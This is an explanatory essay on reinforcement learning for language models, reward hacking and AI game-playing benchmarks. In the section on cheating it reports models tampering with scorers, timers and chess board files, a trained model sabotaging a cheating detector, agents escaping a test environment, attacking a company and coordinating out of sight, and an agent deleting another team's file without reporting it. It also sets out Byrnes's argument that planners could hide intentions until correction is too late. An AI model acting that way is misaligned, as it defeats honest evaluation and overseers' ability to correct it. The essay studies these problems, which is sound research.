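1. Contractors wrote good answers to thousands of prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them by ordinary prediction.
2. The resulting model wrote between four and nine answers to each of many other prompts. Contractors ranked the answers, and a second network, the reward model, learned to fit the rankings.
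3. PPO adjusted the language model so that its answers got higher scores from the reward model.

The reward model learns from these rankings using the same formula as for the Atari clips, but it gives one number, r, to a whole answer instead of adding up rewards for each step. Ranking collects comparisons efficiently, since nine ranked answers contain 36 pairs.

In the last stage, training adjusts the policy π to raise

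E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ]

Here x is a prompt, y is the current model's answer to it, and π₀ is the model from the first stage. The second term penalises drift from π₀, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose β is 0.5. A good answer has a reward of 2, and training has made it four times as probable as before. The penalty is 0.5 × log 4, or 0.69, which leaves 1.31. A string of flattering nonsense has a reward of 3 because of a flaw in the reward model, but training has made it a thousand times as probable. Its penalty is 3.45, which leaves −0.45.

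The penalty also changes what counts as the best policy. A DQN agent should always take the action with the highest value, but the policy that maximises this objective is

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

Suppose the first-stage model gives a helpful answer 10% of the time and an evasive one 90% of the time, and the helpful answer earns a reward of 2 and the evasive one 0. With β at 1, the best policy is helpful 45% of the time. With β at 0.5, it is helpful 86% of the time. This share approaches 100% only as β approaches zero. Even a perfectly trained model would therefore be a reweighted version of the first-stage model.

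The contractors preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. An OpenAI experiment in 2019 had already shown how much depends on the reward, when a coding mistake made training favour the text that people rated lowest, while the penalty still kept the text fluent. OpenAI had told its contractors to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote nothing else. Reversing the sign of one weight in Samuel's checkers program would have made it go wrong in the same way.

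Subtler faults appear when a language model is optimised too far against a reward model. In another OpenAI study from 2022, researchers used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on the labels it produced. When they trained language models to maximise the smaller models' scores, the large model's score rose at first and then fell. The real game score had followed the same pattern when Ibarz and colleagues trained Atari agents against a fixed reward predictor.

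### Rewards that a program can check

In mathematics and programming, a simple program can often judge a model's output by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running the code against a set of tests. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave the best-documented early example in January 2025 with its model R1, and published a fuller account in *Nature* that September.

The cleanest experiment was R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to RL, with no human examples of reasoning in between. At each training step, the model received 32 questions and wrote 16 answers to each. A rule gave each answer a reward for being correct and another for putting the reasoning and the final answer in the right places. DeepSeek then compared each answer with the others to the same question:

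A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If one answer in a group of four is right and earns 1, and the others earn 0, the right answer has an advantage, A, of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. The update makes every token of the right answer more probable and every token of the wrong ones less probable, within a limit on how much can change at once. A small penalty also discourages drift, as in RLHF. This method, called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), uses the group's average in place of PPO's critic.

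At the start of training, R1-Zero answered 15.6% of questions correctly on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. After 10,400 steps it reached 77.9%, or 86.7% when its most common answer over many attempts was used. Its answers also grew much longer. It was more often right when it checked its work or tried a second approach, so training favoured both, though nobody had programmed it to do either.

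R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. For R1, DeepSeek added readable examples and a later stage that used reward models for qualities such as helpfulness. DeepSeek kept learned reward models out of the reasoning training because it expected the model to exploit them. In the last stage, it used them for only 400 of the 1,700 steps because it had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking.

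### How this differs from Atari

| | DQN | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Starting knowledge | None: random weights | Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens |
| Length of task | About 4,500 actions in a five-minute test game | One answer of up to 65,536 tokens |
| Source of reward | The game's score, often many times per game | A rule, once the answer is complete |
| Number of tasks | One game per network | Many thousands of problems for one network |

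Most of the other differences depend on the model's starting knowledge. GRPO learns about correctness only from groups that contain both right and wrong answers. If a model solves a problem 15% of the time, a group of 16 attempts contains at least one success about 93% of the time. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, nearly every group is all wrong, and the model almost never gets a reward to learn from, like DQN in the first room of Montezuma's Revenge.

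This raises the question of whether RL adds abilities or mainly makes existing ones more reliable. In April 2025, researchers at Tsinghua University compared models before and after this kind of training. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models solved more of the problems when given hundreds of attempts. Training had apparently made the models better at choosing among solutions they could already reach. The study used small models and little RL by 2026 standards, and it does not show that longer training would have the same limit.

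The number of tasks a model is trained on is relevant to whether it has goals. Hubinger and colleagues predicted that varied tasks favour learned search. If they are right, a model trained on thousands of different problems is more likely to be an optimiser than a Pong network is. R1-Zero's written reasoning at least looks like search, since the model tries an approach, finds an error and goes back.

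The length of the interaction also matters. R1-Zero gets no response until it finishes its answer. Developers have since trained models as agents that run programs, read the results and continue for hours. In such training, as in Atari, an early action, including one that interferes with the test, gets credit for what it later makes possible.

### Cheating on tests

METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, reported in June 2025 that recent models were doing just that. OpenAI's o3 cheated in 39 of 128 attempts at one set of research tasks. On a task to write a faster program, it searched the scoring program's memory for the correct answer, returned that, and disabled the clock timing it. METR asked o3 ten times whether such behaviour fitted what the user wanted, and it answered no every time. Instructions not to cheat made little difference. On a second set of tasks, o3 cheated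 in only 8 of 1,087 attempts. One likely reason is that in the first set the model could often see how its work would be scored.

*You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes the same problem in chess. The research group Palisade told models to win against Stockfish, which they could not do by playing fairly. o3 tried to tamper with the game in 88% of its runs, for example by editing the file that stored the board, and never won fairly. An earlier model, o1-preview, tried to hack the game in 36% of 123 runs.

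The models Palisade tested had much the same goal as AlphaGo, but they could also run commands on a computer. The user told them to win, so the test is better evidence of the methods a model will use than of its own goals.

Ordinary tests can miss this behaviour. The GSO benchmark tests whether models can make real software run faster without breaking it. *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* reports that when GSO's creators added a detector for cheating, they found that up to 30% of a model's attempts were reward hacks that had passed the correctness tests. Another difficulty, according to *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, is that people have found most known cases after the fact in frontier systems, where controlled study is impractical.

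In November 2025, Anthropic published a more controlled study, which Amodei drew on for the example of cheating in his essay. Researchers gave a pretrained model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it with RL on real tasks where those tricks worked. One trick was to make the test program stop early with the code that signals success. Around the time the model began to cheat regularly, it got worse on every measure of misalignment the researchers used. For instance, when asked to help write a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the tool in 12% of trials, though training had never rewarded sabotage. RLHF afterwards made the model behave well in ordinary conversation, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

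Cheating can spread without a learned desire for reward. In *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, models learned to imitate examples of minor cheating, without any RL. Successful cheating on tasks where it would do serious harm rose from 28% to 78%. All the tasks were artificial and similar in structure, which probably helped the habit carry over. Still, the result fits better with the idea that a model picks up the persona of a cheat than with the idea that it learns to value a score.

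By 2026, organisations outside the laboratories were measuring cheating directly. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to look for attempts by other models to break the rules in its tests of hacking skills. It treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report, lists the rates for five models, each tested 475 times, which ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The models did not always admit to cheating when researchers asked.

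The security company Gray Swan reported a much wider range in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table also includes figures from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
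| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | Various | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table mean little. The likely range for Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers.

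An average also counts a minor shortcut and a serious attack equally. Faisal recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's scorer.

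### Does training on reward produce reward seekers?

The developers in Gray Swan's table all train their models partly on rewards, yet the models' cheating rates range from 0.8% to 62.8%. The rates differ greatly even between two Google models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Neon. This variation is hard to reconcile with the idea that training on rewards reliably produces systems that pursue a high score, because such systems would be expected to cheat wherever it was easy and likely to go unnoticed. AISI concluded from its own tests that cheating depends largely on training techniques, including alignment training, and not only on how capable a model is.

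But a low rate could mean either that a model has learned to do what the user asked, or that it cares about its score and has learned that graders often catch cheats. The two kinds of model would behave alike on any test where the second expected someone to check, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had already shown that models can sometimes tell when they are being tested.

A high rate is ambiguous too. Gray Swan's tests do not update a model's weights, so a model that deceives the scorer gets no reward for it. It may be repeating a habit that was rewarded in training, like the CoinRun agent that ran right. The benchmark also counts some careless or ruthless behaviour that need not involve any interest in scores or reward. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file another team was still using and did not report it.

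Better evidence would come from tasks in which the grader rewards something the user doesn't want. Suppose the user wants a correct program, and the model learns that a faulty grader will give full marks only to an incorrect one. A model whose goal is to help the user should write the correct program, while one whose goal is a high score should write the incorrect one. A single result would be hard to interpret, because the model might have treated the grader's rule as part of the user's request. A consistent pattern across many different tasks would be more convincing.

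### The case for learning from experience

Some RL researchers think that language models still depend too much on human data. In "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton divide recent AI into three periods. Game agents such as AlphaZero learned in simulations, and language models then learned from human writing. Silver and Sutton expect the next systems to learn mainly from what happens when they act. Such an agent would:

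- learn over months or years, instead of in short separate conversations
- act through the same kinds of channels as people do, including computers and sensors
- receive rewards from measurable results, such as exam marks or a person's heart rate
- plan with its own model of the world, without always reasoning in human language.

Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program for proving mathematical theorems. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written, then generated about 100 million more through RL. Mathematics suits this approach unusually well because a computer can check every proof.

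For other goals, Silver and Sutton propose having a network choose which measurements to reward, and using people's satisfaction with the results to adjust that choice. If a user asks to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps walked, and the user could correct it if the agent's advice became excessive. Ibarz and colleagues' Atari results give this idea some support, because reward hacking lasted only when the reward predictor stopped learning.

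Sutton has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they argue that the world is so much more complex than any agent that every agent must rely on rough approximations and keep adjusting them to the part of the world it is in. They call this the big world hypothesis. A language model's weights stay fixed while people use it, so in their view it stops learning just when it meets the situations that matter.

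Developers hope to overcome the limits of human writing with synthetic data, which programs generate. Sutton called this "a big mistake", because any program that generates data describes a much smaller world than the real one. Sonya Huang, who interviewed Sutton and Javed, objected that several self-driving car companies had trained mostly in simulation and done well. Javed answered that engineers had to notice each difference between the simulator and the road and correct it by hand. He wants agents to learn their own simulators, which they could then correct from experience.

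The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new damages what a network has already learned. DQN reduced a related problem by replaying old experience. Oak Lab wants to give each weight its own learning rate, so that most weights barely change when the agent meets a new example. It also plans to keep adding new random units, because ordinary training uses up the network's initial variety. Sutton considers forgetting "totally curable", but Javed said a language model would have to learn from scratch with the new methods, which could not simply be applied to an existing one.

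MuZero is an obvious counterexample to Sutton's further claim that nobody had yet made a system that learns a model and then plans with it. DreamerV3 is another if planning is defined more loosely. It is easier to defend Javed's narrower claim that no system learns a model and plans with it using abstractions it has discovered for itself, such as taking a flight to another city, rather than predictions of the next moment.

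Continual learning would also matter for Turner's argument about reward. A model with fixed weights will not change if it discovers a way to tamper with its reward after release, but in an agent that keeps learning, a single success at tampering could strengthen the behaviour that led to it.

### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, who works on aligning AI systems that would learn roughly as brains do, agrees with Silver and Sutton that the most powerful AI will probably learn mainly from experience, but he finds this terrifying. He argues that agents built mainly on RL and planning would by default be ruthless, caring about people only as a means to something else.

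He begins by noting that these algorithms look for whatever scores well under a reward function, which is computer code that runs as written, whatever its author meant. In one of his examples, a program evolved to play five-in-a-row on an unlimited board won by requesting moves so far away that its opponent ran out of memory and crashed. That was harmless because the programmers could notice the trick and block it. A much better planner would foresee that people might try to correct it, and could hide its intentions until it was too late for them to do so.

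Byrnes therefore doubts that user feedback can fix Silver and Sutton's proposal. An agent rewarded for its user's fitness might get the most reward by forcing the user to exercise, and an agent rewarded for reported satisfaction might get the most by controlling the reports. If every reward function the system can choose from has consequences like these, choosing cleverly among them does not help.

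He allows that the agent might want something other than reward itself. For example, it might want a button pressed because that had always come before the reward, and have no wish to bypass the button. He also doesn't think it would need a single goal. He worries that none of its goals would include people's welfare, and he knows of no reward function that would reliably give it such a goal. He believes human brains also learn by RL and planning, and people are often kind, so he thinks a solution probably exists. He has spent years looking for it in the brain's own reward system.

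Byrnes thinks this argument mostly doesn't apply to today's language models, because they get most of their behaviour from imitation. Pretraining on polite replies directly makes a model more likely to write polite replies. An RL agent that sees a man queue for ice cream learns only that queuing leads to ice cream, and will join the queue only if it already wants some. Byrnes therefore takes a language model's apparent kindness as some evidence of real kindness, with reservations. He also thinks models have become slightly more ruthless as developers have used more RL.

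The game results support part of his case, because they show that training often finds loopholes its designers missed. But the boat in CoastRunners and the evolved five-in-a-row program had no concept of people, so their indifference to people is weak evidence about how an agent that understood them would turn out. Byrnes would reply that understanding people does not make anyone care about them, as soldiers and hunters show.

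Gray Swan's figures are less relevant to Byrnes's argument than they seem. Several of the newest models are among those that cheat least, which is not what we should see if more RL simply made models more ruthless. But Byrnes expects developers to keep fixing bad behaviour successfully until their systems can plan around the fixes. He would therefore predict falling rates of cheating for now, and so would someone who thought the problem was on its way to being solved.

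## Testing language models on games (from 2024)

In 2024 a project called Atari-GPT tested how well language models that accept images could play Atari games. DQN had started with random weights and adjusted all of them using the game's score, but a language model usually gets no training on the game it is about to play. Researchers either tell it the aim in words or leave it to work the aim out, and its weights stay fixed during play.

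Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish reusing a learning method from reusing trained weights in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*. DQN and AlphaZero reused only the method, while a language model uses the same weights for every game. The model's aim is part of its input, so a researcher could ask it to win one game of Pong and lose the next. A good score is therefore evidence that the model can pursue an aim someone gives it, but much weaker evidence about any aims of its own.

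### Pokémon and the harness

A language model only produces text, so it needs a program called a harness to connect it to the game. The harness sends the model the screen, turns its replies into button presses and determines what the model remembers.

The Pokémon runs of 2025 showed how much a model's performance depends on the harness, the software that connects it to the game. In February, Anthropic began streaming Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempt at Pokémon Red, a role-playing game from the 1990s in which the player explores a region and must defeat eight gym leaders. The harness supplied screenshots, button commands and a place to keep notes. The model needed notes because a run takes tens of thousands of actions and soon exceeds what it can read at once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat three gym leaders, while a Claude model from the year before had failed to leave the house where the game starts.

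In May, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue, which is nearly the same game. Gemini had more help, so the result doesn't show that it was the better player. Joel Z, the independent developer who ran the attempt, gave it information from the game's memory, a text map of the squares it had explored, and extra copies of the model with instructions for finding routes and solving boulder puzzles. He asked viewers not to treat the run as a benchmark, and he kept improving the harness during the run. Google reported that the first run took about 813 hours and that a second, with the finished harness, took about half as long.

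Gemini's prior knowledge could also mislead it. In a later remake of the game, the player needs tea to get past a guard. The original has no tea, but Gemini spent many hours looking for some. Once a mistake like this got into the goals and summaries that the harness fed back to it, the model could pursue an impossible goal for a long time. But the goal was in those notes, and correcting them might have ended the pursuit.

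### AtariBench

In *AtariBench*, Fu, Huo and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 20 Atari games, using ALE and a much simpler harness. They chose games that depend on judging movement and that a person could understand from a 30-second clip. The set includes Breakout, Seaquest and Q*bert, but not Montezuma's Revenge.

Each prompt explains the game's aim and controls. It also contains the current frame, the three most recent turns and the three most recent turns in which the model scored, lost points or lost a life. The model writes a short thought and then one to ten actions, each lasting a tenth of a second. The game pauses while the model thinks, so slow models are at no disadvantage. The harness also adds a text notice when the model has lost a life or its score has changed.

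Every run lasts 30 seconds of play, and a game that ends early restarts immediately. Fu and colleagues fixed the length because a model's attitude to risk could otherwise affect how long it played. In an earlier trial on the shooting game Phoenix, they added a warning that avoiding bombs was the top priority. They sorted 100 samples of each model's written reasoning by whether it focused on survival or points. The number focused on survival rose from 19 to 25 for Gemini 2.5 Flash but fell from 34 to 16 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so telling a model what to prioritise evidently does not guarantee that it will do so.

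The nine models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 3 Flash and 3.1 Pro; OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini; Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6; and the Chinese models GLM 5.1 and DeepSeek V3.1. Each model played every game ten times. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 had the best average ranks, and random play came near the bottom.

Fu and colleagues also ran RL agents that other researchers had trained with a form of PPO, one agent per game. These agents were publicly available for 16 of the 20 games and ranked first on 14. Their lead is not surprising, because each agent had practised its game at length while the models had only read the instructions. The reasons for the models' mistakes are more informative than the ranking.

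The researchers had a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, check 300 turns by three of the players for mistakes. It found mistakes in 106. The largest group, 41, involved misjudging how something was moving or where it would go. In Breakout, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro described the ball as moving down and to the right when it was moving down and to the left, then sent the paddle right five times. Only four mistakes came from poor exploration or misunderstanding the task. The Pong agents that tracked the opponent's paddle were roughly the opposite, since they moved accurately but showed no sign of knowing what the game was about.

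More memory did not always help. In one Breakout test, Gemini 2.5 Flash received the whole history of each run instead of a selection from it. In the second half of these runs, it chose to do nothing on 49% of its turns, compared with 0.7% with the shorter history.

The tested models are older than the best of December 2026, and the age difference probably matters. Fu and colleagues wrote 60 multiple-choice questions about frames from the games. They put them to the players and also to GPT-5.6 Sol, to check that it was a suitable judge:

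| Model and reasoning effort | Seeing objects | Judging motion | Choosing an action |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6, high | 65% | 72% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 100% | 69% | 82% |
| GPT-5.4, low | 91% | 74% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 88% | 93% | 98% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did far better on motion, the players' main weakness. But answering questions about a few frames is easier than playing, so these figures do not measure how well it would score in the games. OpenAI has since released stronger models.

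### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, has 135 environments, all of them abstract, turn-based games. Unlike AtariBench, which provides the model with an explanation of each game, it comes without instructions. The player has to find out what each action does, what the rules are and what counts as success, then plan how to achieve it.

The benchmark also measures how many actions the player needs. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public before the launch, and people can solve every environment. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions among those who completed it. A program that tries everything may eventually finish a level, but it will score poorly on this measure.

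At launch, the best models scored under 1%. Models released soon afterwards did no better, according to ddxgz, in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, which gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* then reported a very large jump for a model OpenAI released in September 2026. The result depended on the harness:

| GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's memory features |
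|---|---:|---:|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. In November 2026 the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with the adapted harness and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard harness, so the choice of harness can change which model looks better.

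The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises OpenAI's use of the higher figure for GPT-6 Astra. It cites two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who use "benchmaxxing" to mean rerunning tests under different conditions until the result improves. OpenAI said most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, which cannot explain a 37-point difference.

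The criticism is fair when somebody compares one company's adapted score with another's standard score, but it is weaker as an argument that the model did not really solve the games. Joel Z's harness contained tools for Pokémon's particular difficulties, whereas OpenAI's memory features contain nothing specific to ARC-AGI-3. They let the model remember its own reasoning between moves, as people do.

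With the memory features, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected that people would still need fewer actions than AI even after AI could finish the games.

Astra's notes are better evidence of planning than its score. For each game, the model invented a shorthand to record where objects were, the rules it had inferred and the order of actions to take. One note reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". In a separate test where it could also run code, it wrote programs to search for routes through a maze, predict the movements of guards and check its predictions against what happened. Those programs were optimisers in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, but the model had written them during play, for a goal it had worked out itself.

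These goals were still confined to one game at a time. ARC Prize notes that the environments are predictable and have a definite end, unlike most of the real world. It does not claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence.

### Slay the Spire

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests models on longer games that people play for fun. In Slay the Spire, the player fights up a tower using a deck of cards, adds cards along the way and starts again after dying. By October 2026, the best models won more than 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest (Chen, 2026, *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?*). Six months earlier, the best models had struggled to win at all (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

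Fujiwara (2026), *『Slay the Spire』最高難易度を最新AIモデルにプレイさせると“後半でやたら苦戦する”との研究。安全第一すぎて死ぬ*, is a Japanese news report on a study in which models including GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1 played *Slay the Spire* at its highest difficulty. The models struggled late in the game because they had played too safely. Dangerous fights give some of the best rewards, so a player who avoids them may reach the top floors with a weak deck.

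An agent that perfectly maximised its chance of winning would take those risks. The models may have been following a generally sensible habit of protecting their health, or they may have been trying to win and misjudged the odds. Their results alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Learning from repeated play

There is plenty of advice online about Slay the Spire, so a model may have learned a lot about the game in training. To test whether models can learn from experience, Epoch AI chose Earthborne Rangers, a fairly obscure board game about exploring a wilderness. The game is played almost entirely with cards, and Epoch gave the models a text version, so difficulty interpreting images should not limit their performance.

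In the usual test, a model plays the opening part of the game ten times and has to discover the 21 objectives. Only the last two games count, and the model is told this, so it can use the first eight to experiment. Its weights do not change, so it can carry lessons forward only in its notes and in the summaries that replace old parts of its history.

At first, practice did not help. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice*, published in July 2026, found no improvement even over 30 games. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored far fewer than an expert's 20 objectives.

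Much of the trouble came from fatigue, which removes cards from the player's deck. A day in the game ends when the deck runs out. The expert lost about 0.6 cards a round to fatigue and could play about 15 rounds a day. Random play lost 3.5 cards a round and lasted about five rounds. The two models lost 2.1 cards a round and lasted fewer than eight rounds.

The models also experimented very little. The choice of deck can double the highest score a player can reach, but they mostly kept to one or a few of the 32 basic types. Gemini 3.1 Pro ended several practice games as quickly as it could to get to the ones that counted, whereas an agent that was good at maximising its final score would have used that practice. The models did not find a way to score higher, even though they had a clear numerical goal.

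In September, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one very powerful card, according to Epoch AI's page for the researcher, *Benjamin Ou*. The card let the model avoid most of the problems of fatigue and travel. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* calls this a legitimate way to play, and the best human tester had used the card too. Epoch still banned the card because it wanted to measure general skill at the game rather than whether a model could find a single trick.

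A model can also score highly by playing well from the start, so Epoch calculates a separate learning score. Epoch takes the most objectives the model reached in either of the last two games, after eight practice games, and subtracts the most it reached in either of two games without practice. In July these scores were close to zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had a learning score of five in one version of the test, and other leading models had scores of two or three.

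Ou later reported, in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten games. The human figures come from only 13 people, and Epoch measured their learning differently, comparing their first two games with their last two. People may have taken the early games less seriously, which would exaggerate how much they learned, though Epoch saw no sign of this.

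Outside auditors argued in July that the test might hide some of the models' ability to learn. For example, agents filled their notes with irrelevant stories and left contradictions in them. The auditors suggested making the models reorganise their notes regularly, but Epoch refused because it considers keeping good notes part of the skill. The improvement since then is evidence that a model with fixed weights can learn from experience to some extent, although ten games is very little compared with the months or years that Silver and Sutton have in mind.

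### Any new game, at human speed

Several researchers argue that no fixed set of games is enough, and that a general AI should be able to learn any new game about as quickly as a person. In *AI GAMESTORE*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) propose testing AI on all the games people might design for each other. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence also covers a vast range of tasks, but Ying and colleagues object that most of its weight would fall on games nobody would build or enjoy. They think human games are a better sample because people design them as small versions of real activities, such as planning a battle or judging another person's intentions. A possible weakness is that people rarely make games out of dull but useful work, such as the accounting Karpathy would have preferred as a test.

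As a first step, researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write simplified versions of 100 popular games from Apple's App Store and the PC games shop Steam. People tried these and asked for corrections. Each game took about half an hour to produce, so researchers can keep adding new ones. Most of the games remain private to keep them out of training data.

In the experiment, 106 people each played ten of the games for two minutes per game. Seven models played all 100 for the same amount of game time, and the game paused every second so the model could choose its next actions. The best model's overall score was 8.5% of the human median.

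That figure is a geometric mean, which is very sensitive to failure. Ying and colleagues counted any score below 1% of the human median as 1%. A model that matched people on half the games and failed completely on the rest would therefore score √(100 × 1), or 10%. The tested models made almost no progress on 30 to 40% of the games and reached 10 to 30% of the human level on most of the others. They did worst on games that required memory, planning or working out unfamiliar rules.

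Julian Togelius and colleagues make a similar argument, summarised in NYU's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game*. RL agents need enormous amounts of practice and can fail after a small change to the game, as HackAtari also showed. Planning programs need a fast, accurate simulator, which most modern video games do not provide. Language models often depend on a harness built for one game and do surprisingly badly at unfamiliar games. Togelius and colleagues want an AI that can learn a game it has never seen in about the time a skilled person needs, perhaps tens of hours, without practising in a huge number of simulations. They consider this far beyond current systems and expect it to require new designs.

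The newest results count against part of this. GPT-6 Astra learned games it had never seen, without instructions, and usually needed fewer actions than the median person. The latest models also improve almost as much as people do over ten games of Earthborne Rangers, which would take an experienced person 20 to 40 hours, close to the amount of practice Togelius and colleagues suggest. When Astra could run code, it wrote its own simulations of some ARC-AGI-3 games, so the lack of a ready-made simulator is not always an obstacle. This turned an unfamiliar game into a programming problem, and Togelius and colleagues describe programming as the one "game" that AI has mastered.

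Their argument is stronger for real-time games. ARC-AGI-3, Slay the Spire and Earthborne Rangers are all turn-based, so a model can think for as long as it likes before each move. Models did much worse on AtariBench and AI GameStore, which test faster action, though both pause the game for the model. But the models tested in AI GameStore included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which are even older than those in AtariBench. ARC-AGI-3 scores rose from under 1% to 100% within eight months, so low scores from models of that age are poor evidence of how well the best models of December 2026 would play a fast game they had never seen.
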